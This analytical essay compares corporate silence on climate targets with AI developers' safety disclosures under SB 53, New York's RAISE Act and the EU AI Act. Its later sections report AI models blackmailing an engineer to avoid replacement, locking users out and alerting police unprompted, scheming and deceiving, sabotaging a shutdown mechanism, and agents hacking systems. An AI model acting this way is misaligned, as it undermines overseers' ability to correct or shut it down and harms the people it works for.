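Companies rarely explain why they have gone quiet, and several possible reasons often occur at once. A campaign group may be attacking a company while lawmakers are writing new rules and its profits are falling. To isolate the effect of critics, researchers need to compare companies that all had something good to announce, only some of which were under attack. Two business scholars at Brigham Young University found such companies in a stock index.

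### Companies that didn't mention an honor

The Dow Jones Sustainability Index recognizes companies that score in the top 10% for sustainability. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) checked whether companies that had earned a place in the index mentioned it in their sustainability reports, press releases and regulatory filings from 1999 to 2014.

Most companies did publicize their place in the index, and more did so over time. In LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence*, Carlos and Lewis report that 15% of members did so in 1999, the index's first year, and 78% in 2014. Companies were less likely to publicize it if they had recently had an oil spill, an environmental lawsuit or similar trouble.

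Advanced Micro Devices, a chip company, joined the index in 2002 and promoted its membership for several years. In early 2006 an environmental group sued over the company's plan to build a campus in a sensitive watershed near Austin, Texas. According to the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, an academic partnership to which Carlos and Lewis belong, the company then said nothing about the index for two years.

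Carlos and Lewis found this effect when the threat to a company's reputation directly contradicted what membership implied. That is good evidence for their explanation that companies feared looking hypocritical, because a company merely distracted by a crisis would have no reason to care whether the crisis was about the environment. The effect was also stronger for companies with better environmental reputations, which are the ones that Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts will go quiet.

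The effect can't have silenced many companies, though, because by 2014 only 22% of members were silent for any reason, including those that had never thought the index worth mentioning. The Alliance reports that the "green hush" grew as the index became more prominent. Both can be true if that prominence gave most companies more reason to advertise their membership but made membership more embarrassing for the few in trouble.

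The study also can't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of the events being criticized. A company that has just spilled oil might feel awkward about advertising an environmental honor even if no campaigner had noticed the spill. In the Advanced Micro Devices case, the critics were suing, so the company may have been following its lawyers' advice.

Activists were objecting to things like a building site or an oil spill, not to anything these companies had disclosed. The companies responded by no longer publicizing their membership in the index. That membership was public anyway, so readers lost very little information. Carlos and Lewis therefore show that criticism of a company's conduct can stop it from praising itself. They didn't test whether criticism of a company's report makes the next report less detailed.

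Lewis suggests that campaigners might achieve more by working with industry leaders than by stoking outrage that silences them. But the study measured what companies said, not how they behaved. If a campaign stops a company from damaging a watershed, that benefit outweighs the company not mentioning a stock index for two years.

### Utilities that understated their emission cuts

Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, studied what they call *brownwashing*, a more serious kind of reticence in which companies understate their environmental achievements. They examined 54 American electric utilities that reported emission cuts to a voluntary government registry between 1995 and 2003. The registry had loose rules, but the utilities also had to report their fuel use to a federal regulator, and executives could face penalties for inaccurate reports. Kim and Lyon used the fuel figures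 to estimate the true change in each utility's emissions.

They then divided the gap between reported and actual cuts by the reported cut. A utility that reported a cut of 100 tons but achieved 120 would score −20%. The average score was 2.5%, a slight exaggeration. Many utilities reported figures close to the truth, but others substantially exaggerated or understated their cuts.

Understatement was linked to pressure from investors. Some states deregulated their electricity markets during this period, which ended utilities' guaranteed return on investment and made managers more dependent on shareholders. Utilities in those states tended to report less than they had achieved, especially when profits were low. Kim and Lyon cite studies in which share prices fell by about 1% after companies announced voluntary emission cuts, so the utilities had some reason to worry about investors' reactions.

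Environmentalists seem to have had the opposite effect. Kim and Lyon estimate that a one-billion-dollar fall in profit increased understatement by 188% in a deregulated state with no members of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, and by 133% in one with an average number of members. In another of their models, the same fall in profit increased understatement by only 16%, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Scrutiny reduced exaggeration even more than understatement, probably because companies with well-informed neighbors find it harder to misstate their records in either direction.

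This is evidence against the deterrence claim, but Kim and Lyon also mention an earlier study of theirs that offers evidence for it. Utilities headquartered in states with many Sierra Club members were less likely to join the registry. As a group, the utilities that stayed out had cut their emissions, while those that joined had increased theirs but reported cuts. Environmentalists may have scared good performers away from disclosing, or utilities with alert critics may have seen no point in joining a registry that was mostly useful for exaggeration. The number of Sierra Club members in a state measures how many potential critics a utility had, not what they said about it, so it can't show which explanation is right.

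In University of Michigan News' *Brownwashing*, Lyon summarizes the results as "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely." For a struggling utility in a deregulated state, the closest watchers were its shareholders.

### Customers who weren't interested

Some companies stay silent partly because few customers are interested. An article in Monash Lens, a Monash University publication, discusses Australian companies that measure, reduce and offset their emissions and earn a carbon-neutral certificate, but don't advertise it. It gives two main reasons. Few customers know what carbon neutrality is or ask for it, so companies don't want to pay for advertising, and many companies fear public accusations of greenwashing.

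These reasons reinforce each other. A company that expects its certificate to win customers might accept some risk of criticism, but if customers don't care, even a small risk is enough to keep it quiet. The same article reports that companies that sought certification for a competitive advantage promote it actively, while those that sought it out of altruism or to keep the community's goodwill tend to stay quiet more often. Critics may therefore have the most influence over companies with the least to gain from publicity.

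The article doesn't estimate how much each reason matters. This silence may also be no great loss, since the NewClimate Institute was glad to see companies withdraw carbon-neutral claims that depend on offsets.

### Who was watching the pledge-makers?

If scrutiny makes companies go quiet, companies that set climate targets should have faced a lot of it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) tested this in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* by following 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project.

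About 61% of the companies met their targets and 9% missed them. The other 31% stopped reporting on their targets without ever saying they had met them. Finnair was one, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). When 2020 came, the airline didn't mention its old target in its financial statements, but it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

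Jiang and colleagues also looked for press releases and news stories about how the targets had turned out.

| What happened to the target | Companies | Companies that issued a press release | Companies in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Missed, and the company's sustainability report acknowledged it | 26 | 0 | 3 |
| Missed, and the company's sustainability report didn't acknowledge it | 52 | 0 | 0 |
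| Missed, no sustainability report found | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, journalists covered only FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted the failure. Jiang and colleagues note that the public may punish companies that are honest about failure more than those that hide it. The coverage supports the first part of the deterrence claim, that disclosers receive more criticism than silent firms.

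The punishment was rare, however. Of the 26 companies that admitted failure, 23 got no coverage. Across all the companies that missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, the tone of environmental news coverage, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. Kraft Heinz and FedEx may have been exceptions, though two companies are too few to rule out coincidence. Their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected, respectively, in the two weeks or so around the news stories, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year.

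By contrast, media coverage became more favorable and environmental ratings rose after companies announced their 2020 targets. More companies made the news for announcing a target than for its outcome, and most received very little attention after the announcement.

Companies can fear criticism even when it is rare. But the bad press about the three companies can't have caused the 320 companies whose targets disappeared to stop reporting, because they stopped before it appeared. Only 15% of the 320 stopped in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances either.

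A simpler explanation for the disappearance of many emissions targets is that companies were going to miss them. Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome of some disappeared targets from companies' published emissions, and 63% of those would have been missed. The other 37% are harder to explain because the companies would have met them, though some of these companies had probably moved on to more ambitious targets.

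Some of the 320 may also have reported their results outside CDP. Jiang and colleagues read sustainability reports only for the companies that missed their targets. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) compared CDP's data with companies' own public documents and found that the CDP data left out a substantial number of targets, especially in recent years.

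Jiang and colleagues' comparisons across countries and companies also fit poorly with the deterrence claim. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions got more media coverage. If media attention drove companies into silence, one would expect the opposite. But better-run companies may attract more coverage, so this doesn't prove that media scrutiny kept targets from disappearing.

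Companies were more likely to have a target disappear in countries that require environmental disclosure (34%) than elsewhere (22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may prefer dropping a target to missing it. They also say that companies in countries without such rules may have reported success less reliably.

Companies can also avoid admitting failure by changing a target before it falls due. Aldy and colleagues built a database of climate targets from the public documents of 2,986 American companies between 2000 and 2024. Salvador (2026), in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, reports that 83% of the companies in the database that had announced an emissions target revised it before its deadline. About 42% of the revisions weakened the target, 15% strengthened it, and the rest left its level unchanged.

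A company can easily change a target unnoticed if nobody compares the new target with the old one. Until Harvard released its database in September 2026, an outsider would have had to search years of reports to make that comparison for many companies. The number of companies with targets fell by 7% in 2024, from 1,135 to 1,056. These figures don't show why the companies acted, and a company that revises its target in public hasn't gone silent.

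### New laws and lawsuits

Canada provides the clearest case of companies going quiet on a known date. In June 2024, Parliament changed the Competition Act so that companies making environmental claims about their business must be able to support them using an "internationally recognized methodology", or face penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil-sands producers, immediately removed all the content from its website and social media accounts. It said that it stood by what it had published but didn't know how the authorities would interpret the law.

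Environmental groups had already been attacking the alliance. In 2023, Greenpeace Canada complained to the Competition Bureau about the alliance's advertising, and the bureau opened an investigation, but the website stayed up. The alliance took it down only when it faced large fines under rules that nobody had yet interpreted.

It is hard to say how much the public lost. The alliance had been promoting a huge carbon capture project that it hadn't built, so some of the missing material described plans rather than achievements. Royal Bank of Canada's response was more worrying because it withheld information that would have helped outsiders judge the bank. In 2025 the bank dropped its sustainable finance target and, citing the new law, declined to publish figures it had calculated on its energy financing.

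In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed removing the methodology requirement and stopping private groups from bringing cases under the new provisions. It said the rules had created uncertainty and that some companies were slowing or reversing their environmental efforts as a result.

The European Union's consumer rules are more specific about what companies may not say. Since September 2026, they have banned general labels such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. They also ban claims that a product is climate neutral because of offsets. Companies will make fewer such claims, but they can still publish their emissions. The Monash article argues that clearer rules could make companies more willing to talk, because they would know which claims are safe.

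Companies can also face lawsuits over environmental claims. In 2022, American shoppers sued Danone over the "carbon neutral" label on Evian water, which gave the company a legal reason to drop such labels as well as an environmental one. In a case brought by the campaign group Fossielvrij, a Dutch court ruled in March 2024 that the airline KLM had misled customers with several environmental claims.

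The KLM case shows why it is hard to separate the effect of campaigners' criticism from the effect of the law. Environmental groups supply complaints and evidence, and sometimes bring the lawsuit themselves. If an airline stops advertising its climate work after losing in court, campaigners are part of the reason, but so is the judge's finding that its claims were misleading.

### Attacks from the other side

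In the United States, companies also face critics who think they are doing too much about climate change. Texas passed a law in 2021 to stop state funds from investing in financial companies that boycott the fossil fuel industry. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the world's largest asset managers, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, had said in 2023 that he no longer used the term "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) because both the left and the right had weaponized it.

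Around the end of 2024, the six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions. The alliance shut down in October 2025.

These critics create a different incentive than environmental campaigners do. A company accused of greenwashing can defend itself by publishing better evidence that its work is real. If a state official objects to the work itself, better evidence gives the official more to object to, so the company can protect itself by keeping quiet or by stopping the work. This reason for silence would remain even if environmental groups stopped criticizing companies.

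Politics also fits the timing of the American decline better than criticism does. Environmental groups had accused companies of greenwashing for decades, yet reporting fell only in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That March, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped defending in court a rule that would have required companies to disclose climate risks. Companies then had less reason to prepare for mandatory reporting and more reason to avoid the government's attention. Even so, Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) found that company commitments worldwide were still rising in September.

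### How much campaigners explain

Criticism by campaigners is probably a minor direct cause of corporate climate silence. The evidence is strongest for missing publicity, such as when a company in trouble doesn't mention an honor, or a company doesn't advertise a carbon-neutral certificate that its customers wouldn't care about anyway. There is much less evidence that campaigners cause companies to withhold emissions data or results against their targets.

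Comparing companies by size gives a rough check on whether criticism deters disclosure. Large, famous companies attract the most attention from campaigners, so they should be the most reluctant to disclose if criticism is a strong deterrent. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that in 2025 climate targets were public at 84% of the companies in the S&P 500 but at only 34% of those in the Russell 3000, a much broader index. This suggests that any deterrent effect is weaker than the other pressures on large companies. It doesn't show that criticism encourages disclosure, because large companies also have more staff and more demanding investors.

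Executives' own explanations don't clearly separate criticism from other causes of silence. In The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets*, 55% of executives named cost or returns on investment as the main reason their companies would delay or adjust climate targets, while 45% pointed to changing regulation and 37% to whether the technology was ready. But these are reasons for changing a target, and a company might have other reasons for not talking about it. Surveys that ask about silence often group several causes together. The Monash article, for example, describes South Pole's respondents as communicating less because of "greater regulation and scrutiny", which could mean fines, subpoenas or critical press coverage.

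Fear of critics can also lead companies to cut emissions more. Aldy and colleagues describe a company that wants a green image but doesn't intend to cut its emissions much. If real cuts make an accusation of greenwashing less likely to succeed, the company may make cuts it would otherwise have avoided. The argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how often this happens. A researcher who counts only the press releases that critics prevented will miss any emission cuts that critics caused.

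Campaigners' indirect influence is larger than their direct influence and harder to measure. Canadian environmental groups had pressed for tougher rules on greenwashing, and when Parliament passed them, the oil-sands companies fell silent within days. The groups' criticism had this effect only after lawmakers backed it with the threat of heavy fines, so attributing the silence to criticism alone would overstate campaigners' power.

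## How AI safety documents differ from climate pledges

The hotels, utilities and chip company in the climate research withheld information that would have made them look good. AI safety documents contain much that makes their publishers look bad, such as a test the model failed or an agent that broke into someone else's computers. Because of this and several other differences, the climate evidence applies better to some AI documents than to others.

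### Bad news

The climate disclosure most like an AI incident report is a company's admission that it missed its emissions target. Journalists occasionally covered these admissions but ignored the companies that didn't admit failure. An AI developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident, so the claim that criticism deters disclosure is more plausible for incident reports than for the stock-index honor that Carlos and Lewis studied.

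Large companies seem more willing to discuss some AI risks than others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Fear of critics might explain the gap, but companies may also mention discrimination more because it was a familiar legal risk long before they built AI. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

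Some of the bad news in safety documents can also help sell a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. This worried the White House, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. But the news also showed potential customers that the model was very good at programming. A developer has no such commercial reason to reveal that a safeguard failed or that its staff skipped a test. If criticism makes developers disclose less, they will probably cut accounts of their failures before they cut descriptions of what their models can do.

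### A handful of developers

The yearly count of net-zero targets covers nearly 2,000 companies, and hardly anyone could follow them all. Frontier AI has far fewer developers. CSIS names five (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) that have agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. A specialist can track every major release from a group that small. In the climate data, 320 companies' targets disappeared without a single news story, but a leading AI developer that released a model without a system card could expect complaints within days.

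This raises the silence penalty, but mostly for whole documents. Readers notice a missing system card, but not a missing result from a test they never knew about. Some omissions are risky when a model is released, because outsiders can run their own tests on it, but they can't test a model that the developer uses only internally. Pressure from specialists should therefore do more to keep developers publishing documents than to keep those documents detailed.

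With so few developers, each one's choice also matters more to the others. Suppose the only silent developer has a quality of 0.3, and one with a quality of 0.9 goes silent too. If readers can't tell them apart, the average quality they assign to silent developers doubles to 0.6, and a third developer will find it easier to go silent. One more silent company among 2,000 would barely change the average.

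The small number of developers also makes the deterrence claim harder to test. Carlos and Lewis could compare many companies that had earned the same honor. With only five developers, researchers can't average out other causes, so they have to examine when each document changed and what the developer removed.

### When governments are reading

Unlike the Peak District hotel owners, AI developers have reason to think that honest disclosure would lead to new laws against them. After the restricted release of Mythos, the White House briefly explored requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. The executive order it issued in June 2026 made the review voluntary. But CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A competitor could conclude that describing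 a powerful model candidly invites restrictions, even if officials would have learned of its abilities anyway.

Restrictions like these can hurt a developer far more than a week of bad press. When they apply to one company's models, they act as a very large penalty for disclosure. A law that covers the whole industry doesn't single out the developer that disclosed, because silent developers have to obey it too. A developer may still keep quiet to make such a law less likely, and its competitors have a reason to want it to. But some developers don't want to avoid regulation. Anthropic, for example, has campaigned for a law that would require disclosure.

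Officials can also use a developer's statements against it. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hacking by its agents that summer. His office's press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the claims at issue as deceptive claims about safety. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. A developer may therefore reduce its legal risk by making fewer public claims about safety, but withholding information from investigators can increase that risk.

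### Speed, trade secrets and security

Developers would have reasons to withhold some information even if nobody criticized them, and one is lack of time. A hotel can write up its environmental work whenever it likes, but a system card is most useful on the day the model comes out. If a competitor is about to release a model, a developer that delays its own to finish and write up the tests could lose customers. A late or missing card may therefore result from a rushed release rather than fear of criticism.

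AI disclosures can also reveal trade secrets. A company that publishes its emissions gives competitors little they can use, whereas a detailed account of how a developer trained its model could help them catch up. xAI went to court to challenge a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

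AI developers can have a security reason to withhold information, which has no real equivalent in climate reporting. Nobody can use a company's emissions data to cause more emissions, but a full description of how testers got past a safeguard could help other people do the same. A developer may be right to leave this out, but it can also use security as an excuse, and an outsider who can't see the missing passage will struggle to tell which. Outsiders can check whether the developer still publishes its conclusion, since it can report that testers defeated a safeguard, and how often, without explaining how they did it.

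### What California requires

Since January 2026, the law has limited how much safety information a large AI developer can withhold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

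SB 53 treats the four kinds of safety document very differently:

| Document | What large developers must publish | What they must tell the state privately | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | The policy, plus any material change and the reason for it within 30 days | Nothing more | How strict the policy is |
| System card | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, by the time of release | Nothing more | Full results and methods |
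| Risk report | Nothing separate | A summary of assessed risks from internal use, normally every three months | A public report |
| Incident report | Nothing | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A public account |

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the private reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. A developer could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without the public learning anything about a particular incident.

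SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It includes, for example, deaths and injuries from a loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The thousands of posts that OpenAI's agents left on a dormant German wiki probably wouldn't count. If a developer stopped publishing accounts of incidents like this, SB 53 would do little to make it resume.

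A developer may redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Redactions are therefore easier to spot than omissions, because a developer has no redaction to describe if it never wrote the passage.

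Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Earlier versions of the bill set it at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that amount. The state can also fine a large developer for breaking its own scaling policy, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

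SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. This makes withholding information riskier for a developer, because its staff can tell officials what it left out.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to publish and follow a risk management framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. An earlier summary,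 Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), gave a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois goes further than California and New York in requiring an independent auditor to examine developers' safety practices every year (Edinger 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation but dropped it. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators took part.

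The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their safety and security duties. Much of the resulting information goes to officials rather than the public. Saeri and colleagues describe the act's disclosure duties as notices to people using AI systems and technical documents for regulators. The code expects developers to publish their safety frameworks, but CSIS notes that developers may redact or summarize them.

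The possible fines are much larger in the EU than in America. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, so developers have reason to care how it reads their safety documents.

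### Attempts to override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state rules. The Trump administration has challenged them in other ways, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws.

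Federal pressure may matter even without a new law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Her proposal should have a better chance after Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 does not apply where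 federal law overrides it, so a federal law with weaker disclosure rules could make some of today's compulsory disclosures voluntary again.

### Does a duty to publish produce candor?

Before California passed its disclosure law, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards. It pointed out that developers could withdraw these documents while publication was voluntary, and that a legal duty would prevent this as models became more powerful. Anthropic already published such documents, so the duty would burden it less than it would a competitor that didn't. But whatever Anthropic's motives, no developer could avoid criticism by publishing nothing if all of them had to publish.

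*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, also supports compulsory transparency as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. Climate reporting offers some encouraging evidence. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European companies.

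However, a law can require a document without making it candid. Emissions are measured in tons, so regulators can require a specific figure and readers can compare companies. The risk that a model will deceive its developer has no comparable unit. SB 53 leaves each developer to choose its own danger thresholds and summarize its own assessments. A developer that resents criticism can meet these requirements with bland summaries.

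The penalties might even encourage developers to make vague commitments. A developer that promises to run a particular test before every release can be fined for skipping it, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing". The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should help by protecting developers that publish honest estimates that turn out to be wrong, though it doesn't reward them for being specific.

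SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its scaling policy if it publishes the new version and a justification. Readers can then compare the two versions, which is harder to do with most companies' climate targets. Anthropic is therefore right about whole documents that the law covers. The law protects detailed test results and public incident reports much less.

### What each explanation predicts

When a developer publishes less after being criticized, the timing alone is weak evidence that criticism caused the change, because one incident can trigger several possible causes at once. Comparing the developer with competitors that nobody criticized is more informative. If they cut the same material at the same time, a shared cause such as a new law becomes more likely, although they may also have seen how critics treated the first developer.

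Private sharing helps distinguish fear of bad press from fear of regulation. A developer worried only about journalists can still show its results to an evaluator who keeps them confidential. A developer that fears new rules takes a risk by giving its results to a government evaluator, because officials could act on them without publishing anything. Outsiders know little about this kind of sharing. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group has sued the Trump administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. System cards give a partial check when they name the evaluators and describe the access those evaluators had.

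The predictions below are only tendencies.

| Explanation | When the reduction comes | What disappears | Who changes | Private sharing with evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | In the next document after heavy criticism | The admissions and results that critics attacked | The criticized developer first, then competitors that expect the same treatment | Continues if evaluators keep results confidential |
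| Fear of regulation | While officials are considering new rules, even without bad press | Evidence that models are dangerous | Developers that the rules would cover | Falls, especially with government evaluators |
| Fear of lawsuits | After a lawsuit or a new liability rule | Specific promises and claims about safety | Developers with similar legal risks | Becomes more guarded, since a court may demand the results |
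| Haste | At rushed releases, often with a fuller document later | The slowest tests, or the whole document for a time | Whichever developer is in a hurry | Evaluators get less time |
| Trade secrets | When a developer has a new method to protect | Training methods and technical details | Developers with a lead to protect, criticized or not | Continues under confidentiality agreements |
| Security | When models become more dangerous or staff find a weakness | Attack methods and details of safeguards, but not the conclusions | Developers with similar models | Continues with trusted evaluators |
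| Poor results or abandoned work | After tests go badly or the work stops | The topics on which the developer did worst | That developer alone | Falls, because it has less that it wants to show |
| Settling for the legal minimum | Once a disclosure law takes effect | Anything the law doesn't require | All the developers it covers | Continues where the law requires it |

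## What happened after system cards were criticized

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, so system cards are the easiest AI safety documents to compare over time. If criticism deters disclosure, whatever critics objected to in one card should be missing or less detailed in the developer's next one. Since 2025, critics have criticized some developers for what they put in their cards and others for not publishing one.

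| Date | What critics attacked | What the developer published next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card | A card some weeks later, and a technical report |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card | A web page about its safety tests in May, but apparently no GPT-4.1 card |
| May 2025 | Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in tests | A separate study of such behavior, and longer cards in 2026 |
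| July 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 without a card | A card in August |
| June 2026 | Anthropic disclosed a hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 | A revised card two days later, and a much shorter card for the next Fable model |

### The Claude Opus 4 backlash

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card that included some alarming test results. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes the best-known test. Anthropic's testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. It learned from the emails that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. The testers had designed the scenario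 so that the model had to either accept being shut down or resort to manipulation.

In another scenario, testers showed the model serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative. It often responded drastically, such as by locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic also disclosed in the card that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often.

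Headlines said that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". On social media, people attacked Anthropic over the model's "ratting behavior", and some pointed out that the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Most of the anger was about the model's behavior, not how Anthropic had reported it. But Anthropic could have avoided the anger, at least for a while, by leaving the tests out of the system card.

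Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company wanted a "race to the top" in which its openness put pressure on other developers to be safer. Goldman thought the backlash could have the opposite effect and make rivals less open about their own models' "creepy behavior". Goldman didn't name a rival that had withheld anything for this reason, but did mention OpenAI's missing card and Google's late one. Both cases date from March and April, so a backlash in late May can't have caused them.

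Some readers complained that Anthropic had disclosed too little. One said in an online discussion that they had expected a thorough account of the blackmail tests but found only a few lines in the card. Stein-Perlman, who wrote the post under discussion, replied that Anthropic had spent 30 pages of the card on alignment and presumably hadn't expected the blackmail result to get so much attention. Anthropic later published a separate study of what it called "agentic misalignment". So the most heavily criticized topic in the card got more coverage, although Anthropic may have planned the study before anyone complained.

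### When critics attacked silence

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card only weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), British lawmakers also questioned the delay, because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. The technical report Google published was also late.

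OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no card, telling the news site TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). The same month, it published a card for two other models, o3 and o4-mini, which it describes as the first under a new version of its Preparedness Framework, then its scaling policy. A developer that decides for itself which models count as "frontier" can skip an inconvenient card without appearing to abandon the practice.

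Outsiders then tested GPT-4.1. CyberScoop reports that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI had no safety report of its own to counter this result. This silence penalty was apparently too small to make OpenAI publish a system card. In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT.

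OpenAI also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub that month, a web page on how it tests its models and how its methods are changing. Within days, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Palisade was reporting its own tests of o3, so OpenAI would probably have faced the same bad news without the page, although Goldman presents the report as a quick response to OpenAI's attempt at openness.

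OpenAI's later cards covered more kinds of harm. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported tests of how its models respond to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and to users who are becoming emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. It published these results in an addendum to an earlier card rather than in a full new card.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission publicly, and xAI published a model card in August. Rivals' employees can evidently be critics too, and they have a commercial interest in making sure that silence doesn't pay.

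Google, OpenAI and xAI all published something after people complained about their silence, which suggests that such complaints can work. But Google may have been planning to publish its card anyway, and the expert's verdict on that card suggests that a developer can end complaints about a missing document by publishing one with little detail.

### A falling transparency score

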